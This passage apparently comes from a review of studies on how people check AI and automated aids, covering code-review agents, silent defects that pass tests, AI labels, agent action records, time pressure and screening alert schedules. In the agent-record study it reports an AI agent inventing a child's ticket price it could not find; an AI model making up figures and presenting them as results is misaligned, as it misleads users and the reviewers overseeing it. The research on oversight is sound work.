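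They also estimate that people and the best agent together could catch 82.1% of the bugs. They calculated this by adding the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change went in (50% of the total) to the 64.2% of the remaining bugs that the agent caught, not by observing people working with the agent. The estimate therefore assumes that reviewers who see the agent's comments still find every bug they would have found unaided and accept every correct comment. The developers who started from a ChatGPT review kept most of its comments but seem to have found far fewer of the bugs it missed, so 82.1% is better read as an upper limit for this agent and these reviewers.

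The agents' odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required knowledge of other files or of how the program behaves when it runs. Agents also did worse on large changes. Earlier research cited by Yang and colleagues found that people have trouble with the same two things, so human and machine errors probably overlap. The overlap is only partial, because human reviewers were relatively better than agents at catching maintenance problems and relatively worse at catching severe bugs.

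The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further changes from two large private collections of company code. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source programs. A reviewer who learned from small public projects how much to trust an agent when it reports no bugs would trust it too much on this code.

### Passed tests as missing flags

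Programmers also rely on automated tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A failed test is a flag, so if a program has a bug but passes every test, a flag is missing. The green check marks that show passed tests may be more persuasive than an unmarked mammogram, because they look like positive evidence that someone has examined the work.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants with at least basic Python skills each used an AI coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct for two of the functions. For another two it contained a bug that made the automated checks fail, and for the remaining two it contained a "silent" defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants could read, test and edit the code, and they knew that code could pass the checks without meeting every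 requirement.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded, so a manager could not have used it to decide which work needed a second look.

The checks were much weaker evidence than they appeared. Four of every six programs were defective at first, and the checks exposed two of them, so half of the four that passed were still defective. In ordinary work, a pass is better evidence because fewer programs are faulty and tests are more thorough. This experiment therefore penalised reviewers for an everyday level of trust, as did the one with deliberately difficult mammograms.

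In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than accept the result of the checks. For example, they ran the code again or asked the agent to look for mistakes. But they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases, and this produced evidence of the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they saw the evidence but didn't recognise what it meant. In another four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

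One task shows why general checking was not enough. The function had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not expose the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. To think of that test, a person has to ask what could be wrong with this particular function. Asking the agent to "check the code" leaves that question to the system that made the mistake.

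Programming skill seems to have helped. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Spending more time may have helped them find the defect, but finding it could also have added time, because they then had to repair it and test the repair. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. In interviews before the experiment, regular AI users said that they check less when they are in a hurry. Showing that the lack of time itself causes missed defects requires an experiment that controls how much time people have.

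Dissanayake and colleagues see suggestive evidence that a visible failure makes people more watchful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

The silent defects that came before the visible failure make this explanation less convincing. Participants resolved about 39% of them. If the failure had made participants more careful and the effect had then worn off, they should have returned to about 39%, not dropped to 9%. The intervening success may have made them complacent, but the 11 cases come from only six people, and chance or differences between those people could account for much of the drop. Across all the silent defects that came after a visible failure, participants resolved 40%, almost the same as before it.

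Results improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second. Participants more often recognised what their checks revealed, though they did not check more often. Before starting the second half, they saw how their first three programs had performed, and one said that an unexpected failure had led to more thorough checking. Everyone received this feedback, so the study can't separate its effect from that of practice.

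All of these figures measure missed defects. Counting how often people rejected or needlessly changed the code in the 72 tasks where it was correct would measure the opposite error. Without that count, greater suspicion after a failure could look like better judgement.

### Code with an AI label

Labelling code as AI-written could affect where reviewers spend their time, even though such a label, unlike a flag, doesn't mark a possible bug. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a passage with the label, and others saw the same passage without it.

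Participants looked at labelled code for longer, especially when it was complex. The label increased viewing time from about 15 seconds to about 20 for a six-line passage, and by about 15 seconds (60%) for a 25-line passage. The length of their eye movements did not change. Shorter movements usually indicate closer inspection, so the researchers interpret this as participants reading labelled and unlabelled code equally thoroughly.

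Distrust of AI may be only part of the reason for the extra attention. The label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and coloured highlighting set the passage apart from the rest of the file. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review, and some repeatedly compared it with the code. The effect might therefore be smaller without the prompt, and showing a prompt with human-written code might have a similar effect.

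Participants also differed in what they looked for. Twenty said they judged labelled and unlabelled code the same way. Among the other twelve, those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style and inconsistency, while those who trusted it less focused on logic errors. The same label could therefore make one reviewer more likely to catch a bug and another less likely. Khojah and colleagues put faults in the files but did not measure whether participants found them, so the extra seconds are evidence of attention, not of higher sensitivity.

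Labels may also draw attention away from the code. In an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, cited by Khojah and colleagues, reviewers looked less at the code and more at its tests when a label said that a machine had written the change. This may make them more likely to miss bugs that the tests don't catch.

### Checking an agent's record of its actions

When an AI agent uses websites or other software on someone's behalf, that person may have to review a final answer and a record of the agent's actions, often with screenshots, instead of a program. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such records, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which can browse the web and run code.

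In the first study, participants used the agent themselves. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve finished attempts were wrong. In six, the agent made up an estimate because it couldn't find the price for a child, and only half of those participants noticed. The record contained the necessary information, but many participants found it long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer.

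The researchers then tried three shorter presentations. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text with links to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each presentation was used with different tasks, so the errors in the checklist tasks may have been easier to spot. Participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this, because it shows that the agent visited the right website but not that it misread the page.

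The third study compared the full record with an improved version that added the checklist, highlighted evidence, and linked each item to the relevant step. Participants judged four answers in each format, two right and two wrong. They had a soft limit of five minutes per answer, after which a timer turned red. The counts in this table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Full record | Record with checklist |
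|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Mean time when people caught the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Mean confidence when people missed it (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Sensitivity was 54% in both formats, and the small rise in specificity could easily be due to chance. The time saving is also uncertain, since its 95% range includes zero. The clearest change was an increase in confidence among people who had accepted a wrong answer, although the range for that increase only just excludes zero.

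The checklist probably contributed to that confidence. It put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's record listed as met, even if the record was wrong. Like the highlights in the students' answer-checking experiment, these ticks gave people a reason to accept the work. With only 24 wrong answers in each format, the study could easily have missed a loss of sensitivity as large as the one those highlights caused. Participants could also search the web freely, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that many redid the task themselves. Redoing the task is a good way to find an error, but it takes about as much effort as not using the agent, and several participants said they would not put in that much effort in everyday work.

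## What does time pressure change when flags are present?

Several of the experiments on text and code had a time limit, such as two minutes per answer in the study of highlights, but everyone in each experiment had the same limit, so we can't tell from them what the limit changed. Studies that varied how much time people had while working with machine help have mostly used images, and less often text and puzzles.

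Time pressure could plausibly improve or worsen the joint performance of a person and an aid. People often override a good aid when they should have followed it, so if haste makes them follow it more, performance should improve. But people also catch some of the aid's errors by checking, and performance should get worse if they no longer have time to check.

Whether time pressure makes reviewers more or less accurate depends partly on how often the aid is right. Suppose an aid gives a yes-or-no verdict on 100 items and is right on 90. An unhurried reviewer overrides half of its wrong verdicts and a tenth of its right ones, which corrects 5 errors, introduces 9, and leaves 86 items right. If time pressure halves both kinds of override, the reviewer is right on 88. With an aid that is right on only 60 items, the same unhurried reviewer corrects 20 errors, introduces 6, and is right on 74. Halving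 the overrides lowers that to 67.

This example assumes that haste reduces good and bad overrides equally. A hurried reviewer may instead keep overruling the aid on first impressions but stop doing the checks that reveal its errors, in which case haste can lower accuracy even when the aid is very reliable. If the reviewer with the better aid still introduces 9 errors but corrects only half as many as before, accuracy falls from 86 to 83.5.

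### A hurried reviewer should rely on flags more

Greater reliance under time pressure isn't necessarily a mistake. People usually tell faulty items from sound ones less well when they have less time, so, like beginners, they have good reason to give the machine more weight. Suppose that haste lowers the d′ of the reviewer in the running example from 1.81 to 1. The machine and the relative cost of a miss stay the same. A reviewer who always uses the ideal criterion would get these results:

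| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flagged targets caught | Share of unflagged targets caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, no flags shown | 70% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Hurried, no flags shown | 43% | 88% | 43% | 43% |
| Unhurried, flags shown | 84% | 94% | 95% | 38% |
| Hurried, flags shown | 79% | 92% | 97% | 5% |

With flags, time pressure lowers this reviewer's sensitivity by 5 points instead of 27. However, the hurried reviewer catches almost none of the targets that the machine missed, and does little more than repeat the machine's verdicts, which would score 80% and 90% on their own. An experiment that reported only the totals would show flags protecting people from time pressure, but would miss that the reviewer had almost stopped checking the machine's verdicts.

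### Searching for targets with a reliable or unreliable aid

The best evidence that time pressure can help comes from *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009). Participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task, using an automated aid whose reliability varied, with different amounts of time available. People under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable, as in the arithmetic above.

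A follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), reports that in the earlier work, people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to comply, and did as well as the aid or better. The follow-up varied how hard the targets were to find, and found that time pressure helped less when they were easy. One likely reason is that people can check the aid's verdict on an easy target at a glance, so most of their overrides are correct and preventing them would help little.

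Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure might be a way to stop people from under-using reliable automation. It would be a crude way, because whoever sets the deadline would have to know in advance that the aid is reliable and the targets are hard to find. And if the hurried person only matches the aid's accuracy, an organisation could do as well by letting the aid decide alone.

### Airport luggage

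Rieger and Manzey (2020) did not find this benefit in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*. In two laboratory experiments, people inspected X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, with no aid, a highly reliable aid, or an aid of low reliability. The aid's advice appeared before they inspected the image in the first experiment, and after inspection but before the final decision in the second.

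Time pressure lowered screeners' performance with or without an aid when the advice came first. When the advice came after screeners had looked for themselves, time pressure hurt only those without an aid. It did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and screeners with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

Because people did worse than their aid, time pressure could have helped by making them follow it more. The experiments found no such benefit, which suggests either that haste did not make people follow the aid enough or that it also made their remaining overrides worse. It may also be that 9 seconds is already a hurried look at a packed suitcase, in which case the experiments compared two degrees of haste.

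The contrast between the two experiments is weaker evidence than the result within each. An effect can appear in one experiment and not in another just by chance, and participants were not randomly assigned from a single pool to receive advice before or after looking for themselves.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured how much of each image people examined by making them uncover it with the mouse. One group had 5 seconds per image and another had 10. For half of the images, people had an aid that was 85% reliable. Time pressure increased the risk of missing a dangerous item even with the aid. It also made people uncover less of the images that contained no dangerous item. Stopping early does no harm on those images, but a screener can't know beforehand which bags are safe.

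Rieger and Manzey's later study, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, used the same mouse method but had people search for target letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure lowered d′ for people searching unaided but had no detectable negative effect on those with a highly reliable aid. People searched less under time pressure. They also searched less when they had the aid, which Rieger and Manzey take as a sign that people followed it without checking thoroughly. At both levels of time pressure, people and the aid together had a lower d′ than the aid alone.

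This closely resembles the hurried reviewer in the table, whose total performance holds up because most of it comes from the machine. But the participants lost accuracy by overruling their aid, whereas the ideal reviewer does at least as well as the machine. And because a highly reliable aid overlooks few targets, people could have missed nearly all of those without much effect on the overall d′.

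The effect of a time limit must also depend on how far it cuts into the time people need. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reviews earlier work in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Without a limit, they typically took five or six seconds. In one experiment, accuracy was about 60% when the photographs appeared for 0.2 seconds, but nearly 90% when they appeared for two seconds or without a limit. Passport control has targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger, which would be plenty of time to compare faces if the officer had nothing else to do.

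### Pathologists estimating the share of tumour cells

The most detailed timed experiment with professionals asked them for an estimate instead of a yes-or-no verdict. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. The experts judged every image first without help and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

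Sensitivity and specificity don't apply directly to a percentage, so the researchers sorted estimates into right and wrong using a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. An estimate was right if it fell on the same side of the cut-off as the true value. They counted a case as automation bias when the expert's first estimate was right, the AI's was wrong, and the expert's second was wrong.

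| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Mean error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Cases of automation bias | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Mean error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure affected the severity of automation bias but not its frequency, because the bias was equally common with and without the countdown but led to larger errors with it. Both parts of that conclusion are uncertain. With 280 estimates in each condition, the true frequencies could differ by about four percentage points in either direction. The difference in severity is based on 19 cases per condition and is only about 1.35 times its standard error, so chance could easily produce a difference that large.

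The 7% figure is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including many where automation bias was impossible because the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The share would be higher among the estimates where the bias could occur. But pathologists often give inconsistent estimates for this task, so some experts may have crossed the cut-off on a second look without any influence from the AI. A second unaided round would have shown how often that happens.

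The AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average, but it did less well at the cut-off that matters for the DNA test. Experts switched to the AI's side of the cut-off in 67 cases, which corrected a mistake in 29 and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, March 2026) extends the analysis of the same experiment. It examines anchoring, the tendency of a final judgement to stay close to a number the person has seen. The group had measured reliance by dividing the distance between an expert's first and second estimates by that distance plus the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. A score of 0 means the expert did not move, and 1 means the expert adopted the AI's number. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, almost the same as in the earlier analysis. The increase under the countdown is unlikely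 to be due to chance.

This measure ignores the direction of the change. If the AI says 50% and an expert goes from 30% to 20%, away from the AI, the score is still 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.25. Hurried estimates vary more, which could raise the score without any change in the AI's influence. The extended analysis therefore adds a regression that treats the second estimate as a weighted sum of the first estimate and the AI's. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, and the weight of the expert's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

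The regression takes direction into account, but it may overstate the effect of time pressure. An estimate made in ten seconds is a poorer guide to what the expert will think two weeks later, and that alone would tend to shift weight from the first estimate to the AI's. The finding that haste increased reliance is plausible and agrees with the drone experiments, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The measured increase with the countdown was small, about the same as the 0.06 drop in reliance, on the same scale from 0 to 1, with each step up a four-step scale of professional experience.

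*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a companion analysis, examines what happens when the AI agrees with an expert's mistake. Experts aligned more closely with the AI when its number resembled their own wrong estimate, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias. Time pressure increased reliance on the AI overall but weakened this link. Hurried experts apparently relied on the AI more evenly, whether or not it matched their own estimate. That would make them less likely to take a shared error as confirmation, but more likely to abandon a correct estimate when the AI contradicted it.

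The countdown increased experts' average error by 1.7 points without the AI and by 0.5 points with it, but the difference between those increases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46).

### Stomach biopsies with and without a one-hour limit

*Clinically applicable histopathological diagnosis system for gastric cancer detection using deep learning* (Song, Zou and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the few timed comparisons that give both sensitivity and specificity. Twelve junior pathologists in China, split into three groups, judged whether each of 100 slides showed cancer. One group used a microscope, one used digital slides on a laptop, and one used digital slides on which an AI coloured suspicious areas and gave a probability of cancer. On 3,212 slides from one hospital's routine work, the AI had a sensitivity of 99.6% and an average specificity of 80.6%.

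The pathologists had an hour for all 100 slides in the morning, or 36 seconds each, and no limit in the afternoon. The hour was tight, since a trainee working as fast as possible had needed 52 minutes in a pilot run. In the group with unaided digital slides, sensitivity was 16.1 points lower with the limit than without it, and specificity was 5.2 points lower. Because both rates fell, the readers must have become worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, and not just more or less ready to report cancer.

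The AI-assisted group's results varied less between the two sessions, which Song and colleagues interpret as a sign that the AI made performance more consistent under a time limit. Comparison with the microscope group makes this less impressive. They list the differences in accuracy in an ambiguous order, but only one reading fits the large drop in the digital group. On that reading, the AI-assisted group was 6.0 points more accurate than the digital group under the time limit, but only 0.8 points more accurate than the microscope group. Without the limit, it led the digital group by 1.8 points and the microscope group by 1.3.

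The time limit therefore seems to have reduced accuracy no more for the microscope users than for the readers with AI. It reduced accuracy most for those viewing slides on a laptop without AI, perhaps because pathologists trained on microscopes need longer to navigate a slide on a screen. An AI that points to suspicious areas would save them that time.

The design adds further uncertainty. The timed session always came first, so practice may have improved results in the untimed afternoon session. Everyone also switched groups between sessions, so each comparison with and without the limit is between different people. With about four pathologists per group, one weak reader could account for much of a drop.

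### Puzzles with advice before or after one's own answer

Time pressure has similar effects when people can check advice by reasoning. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), people chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a list of rules to its symptoms. The best medicine earned one point, a second-best one half a point, and a wrong one nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average of 0.70 points. It also gave a short reason that people could check.

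In the main experiment, 316 participants worked for 20 minutes. Half of the conditions showed two timers, one for the session and one that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. Participants could go over the 60 seconds, but the numbers turned red. In this table, over-reliance means giving the same answer as the AI when its advice was second-best or wrong.

| | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers | Over-reliance, no timers | Over-reliance, timers |
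|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | | |
| Advice before own answer | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

When the advice came first, timers made people 18 percentage points more likely to repeat flawed advice but lowered their scores by only 0.03 points per puzzle. These results are compatible because flawed advice appeared on 40% of the puzzles, so the increase affected about 7% of all puzzles, and second-best answers still earned half a point. Without AI, timers lowered scores by 0.15. The AI's advice therefore helped more under time pressure, adding about 0.23 points per puzzle with timers and 0.11 without them, which gave hurried people a good reason to use it more.

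Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first worked faster than those who saw it after answering, and scored about the same. At those speeds, a 20-minute session would yield roughly 22 points with advice first and 17 with advice afterwards. The extra speed helps if unreviewed items would otherwise pile up. But for a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's errors, the rise in over-reliance matters more than the extra points.

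Participants varied widely around these averages. Swaroop and colleagues split them by how often they repeated flawed advice, a habit that persisted across both halves of the session. Participants who repeated it less often scored higher than both the AI and people working alone, even under time pressure. The others did not clearly outscore the AI. In another condition, which mixed the kinds of help, participants under time pressure who tended to repeat flawed advice scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they saw it after giving their own answer. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that slowing down mainly helps people who would otherwise copy the advice.

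In an earlier experiment in the same work, 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Once they had worked with a timer, they stayed fast without one, and over-reliance was not clearly higher in the timed blocks (p = 0.13). Experiments that test the same people with and without a time limit may therefore understate its effect. The pathology experiment and Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments both used this design.

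### Spotting fake hotel reviews

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. Each person judged eight reviews with a 50-cent bonus for a right answer, eight with an added 80-cent penalty for a wrong one, and eight with a bonus only for right answers given within 30 seconds. One group saw only the verdict, another also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI, and a third also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT.

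The AI was about 86% accurate on the full test set, but the researchers chose the reviews shown to participants so that it was wrong on half of them. The experiment therefore tested how time pressure affects people whose AI aid is no better than chance, and relying on it more could not have improved their accuracy.

In Haduong and Smith's study, time pressure slightly lowered accuracy. Participants took about 20 seconds per review under the limit and 30 seconds without it, so they rushed even though the limit was as long as their usual time. With ChatGPT's explanations, time pressure significantly reduced participants' ability both to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one and to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

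The decline in both abilities means that people got worse at choosing which advice to accept. Haduong and Smith attribute the decline to people relying more on the AI, and one participant did report simply going along with the AI on timed reviews. But greater reliance alone should make people accept more right advice as well as more wrong advice, so it doesn't explain why they accepted less right advice.

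Time pressure can also make people keep their own answer instead of relying on the AI's. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw an AI's recommendation. Giving them less time to form the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, and giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced it. Once people have an answer, they can save time by keeping it, just as people who see the advice first can save time by accepting it.

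The penalty for wrong answers instead made people take about 40% longer over their first judgement, but their accuracy hardly changed. Extra time only helps if a longer look reveals something, and people can barely tell these reviews apart. In earlier work, they were right about 55% of the time.

Explanations might help hurried reviewers by making advice quicker to check. Tatasciore and Loft examined this idea in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, using a task where people managed uncrewed vehicles with an automated aid. They started from the premise that transparency, meaning information about the aid's reasoning, can help people use the aid more accurately, while time pressure can reduce that accuracy and increase workload.

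In the hotel-review experiment, ChatGPT's explanations helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice when there was no added time pressure, but the time limit cancelled that benefit. Word highlights did not prevent the time limit's effects either. Both kinds of explanation take time to read, and ChatGPT could produce a plausible explanation for either verdict. An explanation is more likely to save time if it points to something a reviewer can verify quickly, as the reasons in the alien puzzles did.

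### When each prediction holds

The aid's reliability explains some of the differences between these experiments, but not all of them.

| Task | The aid's reliability | Effect of less time on people with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Drone targets (Rice and colleagues) | High | Better, mainly for targets that are hard to find |
| Drone targets (Rice and colleagues) | Low | Worse |
| Luggage, advice first (Rieger and Manzey) | High or low | Worse |
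| Luggage, advice after own look (Rieger and Manzey) | High or low | No clear change |
| Luggage, mouse search (Rieger and colleagues) | 85% | Worse |
| Letters in a simulated medical image (Rieger and Manzey) | High | No clear change |
| Tumour-cell percentages (Rosbach and colleagues) | Highly accurate on about half of the images | Slightly worse, possibly by chance |
| Stomach biopsies (Song and colleagues) | Sensitivity 99.6%, specificity 80.6% on routine slides | Smaller loss than for unaided digital readers |
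| Alien puzzles (Swaroop and colleagues) | 60% best advice, 20% second-best, 20% wrong | Slightly lower score, more over-reliance |
| Hotel reviews (Haduong and Smith) | 50% on the reviews shown | Slightly worse |

Only the drone experiments support the prediction that haste improves the team's performance. In those experiments, the aid was highly reliable and people with more time ignored it. The prediction that haste makes the team worse holds for unreliable aids and for some reliable ones. A more common result than either is that haste harms people's performance less when they have an aid than when they don't. Neither prediction covers this result, because both compare only hurried and unhurried people who have the same aid.

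How well people used the aid before they were under time pressure probably matters as much as the aid's reliability. In the running example, a hurried reviewer who simply copies the machine has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. That is an improvement for someone who used to ignore the flags and scored 70% and 90%, but a loss on both rates for someone who used to combine the flags with a careful look in the ideal way and scored 84% and 94%. In either case, the reviewer no longer catches any of the targets that the machine misses.

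## Does it matter when the flag appears and what the reviewer is told to read?

An organisation that is short of time can change the reading schedule instead of hurrying its reviewers. It can have fewer people read each item, or have people look twice only where a second look is likely to help. The schedule also determines which errors people can still correct.

### What each schedule can correct

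Flags that are on the screen from the start can correct both misses and false alarms. A flag can lead the reviewer to a target they would have overlooked, and the absence of a flag gives them a reason to drop a false alarm. But reviewers may search unflagged items less, so they tend to miss the targets the machine missed. They read each item once and also spend time checking flags.

If the flags appear only after an unaided read, the reviewer has already searched the whole item. Some systems show an alert only when the reviewer has passed an item that the machine considers suspicious. These alerts can correct a miss but not a false alarm, because none appears when the reviewer reports a sound item. The reviewer still reads every item in full and looks at some of them again. In the running example, the reviewer passes 15 targets and 855 sound items, and the machine flags 12 of those targets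 and about 86 of the sound items. Only 12% of the alerts are right, compared with 30% of all the machine's flags, because the reviewer has already reported most of the targets.

When the machine is an independent second reader, another person reads only the items on which the machine and the first reader disagree. That person can correct any error that only one of them makes, but errors they share go uncorrected. In the example, they disagree on 190 of the 1,000 items, so the process takes 1,190 human readings.

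In triage, some items get two human readers and some get one or none. An item without a human reader takes no human time, but nobody can catch a target in it.

The table compares these schedules using the reviewer and machine from the running example. Reviewers who see flags use them ideally, and the others keep their usual criterion. When two people disagree, a third decides.

| Schedule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Targets caught, of the 10 the machine misses | Human readings |
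|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags from the start | 84% | 94% | 4 | 1,000 |
| Alert after an unaided pass | 90% | 87% | 7 | 1,000, plus 98 second looks |
| Machine as second reader | 83% | 97% | 5 | 1,190 |
| Two people for flagged items, one for the rest | 77% | 91% | 7 | 1,169 |
| One person for flagged items, none for the rest | 76% | 96% | 0 | 135 |
| Two people for every item | 78% | 97% | 8 | 2,192 |

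With the machine as second reader, the team does slightly better overall than two people reading everything, and it needs about half the readings. At 143 seconds per reading, the pace of Jain and colleagues' unaided raters, this cuts the work from 87 hours to 47. But people catch five of the machine's ten misses instead of eight.

These figures assume that everyone errs independently. Where people and machines find the same items hard, a second opinion will correct fewer errors.

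### Flags during the first read or after it

Few studies directly compare showing the AI's output during the read with showing it afterwards. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance*, a systematic review of 38 studies of AI for chest imaging, includes 19 that showed the output during the read and 20 that showed it afterwards, so at most one study did both. Comparing the two groups would also mean comparing different readers, images and AI systems. In the studies that showed the output afterwards, readers could revise their first verdict, and a second look might have improved it even without AI.

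Showing flags from the start does not necessarily slow readers down. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a reader study in which AI support raised sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%. Readers took 146 seconds per case without the AI and 149 seconds with it.

*AI-based software for lung nodule detection in chest X-rays* (2022) tested software that checks X-rays after the radiologist has reported on them. The software compared its own findings with the report and flagged X-rays on which the radiologist might have missed a nodule, a small spot that can be a cancer. Eight readers missed 421 nodules in total, and the software flagged 178 of them (42%). It flagged half of one reader's 82 misses, but only 9 of another's 31 (29%).

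These figures are an upper limit on the benefit, because a flagged miss is corrected only if the radiologist accepts the flag on the second look. In another version, a remote radiologist first removed flags that seemed wrong, which would save the original radiologist time. This lowered the share of misses flagged for another look to 37%, because the remote radiologist also removed some correct flags.

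The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), in which doctors reading prostate scans followed the AI more when they saw its decision in advance. Doctors with AI did better than doctors alone but worse than the AI alone, because they still followed it too little. Seeing the decision in advance therefore moved them closer to the right level of reliance. The researchers also tested feedback on past performance as part of one workflow, so the effect of timing may not be fully separate from that of feedback.

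### Why a second opinion can backfire when targets are rare

A series of laboratory experiments at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tests how prevalence affects an AI that alerts people only when it disagrees with them. *Project 3 Example*, registered as NCT05272189, describes the seventh experiment. Participants judge from the dominant colour whether an array of coloured shapes is "bad". In one condition they work alone. In the other, a simulated AI with a d′ of 2.2 judges the same array and alerts participants only if it disagrees with their answer, which they can then change or keep.

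Twelve participants do both conditions at prevalences of 10%, 33%, 67% and 90%, with 200 test trials in each of the eight blocks. The registry lists the experiment as completed but gives no results. It does report that in two earlier experiments, which prompted this one, people did better with the simulated AI than alone at 50% prevalence but significantly worse at 10%.

The researchers' hypothesis is that the AI's comments are less often right when bad cases are rare. Applying the AI's settings to the reviewer from the running example shows that this is true of only one kind of comment:

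| | 10% prevalence | 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| AI objects to a pass: chance that the AI is right | 33% | 81% |
| AI objects to a report: chance that the AI is right | 82% | 33% |

At 10% prevalence, this reviewer should usually ignore the AI when it suggests that they missed something, and usually accept its suggestion when it flags a possible false alarm. Giving both kinds of objection the same weight will cause avoidable errors, but it doesn't always lower accuracy. If the reviewer accepted every objection, their accuracy would rise from 88% to 92%, which is the AI's own accuracy.

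In breast screening, fewer than 1% of women have cancer, so an alert has to be much more selective to be worth reading.

### Alerts in German breast screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study that tested highly selective alerts in routine work and covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman. For 260,739 women, at least one radiologist used a viewer with AI support.

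The AI system Vara tagged the least suspicious 57% of mammograms as "normal" before anyone read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert and marked the suspicious region, but only if the radiologist had already judged the mammogram normal. It gave no advice on the rest.

Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their verdict after 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, because one suspicious verdict is enough to send a case to a conference, and the other radiologist could have flagged some of these cancers. It will take years of follow-up to learn how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right.

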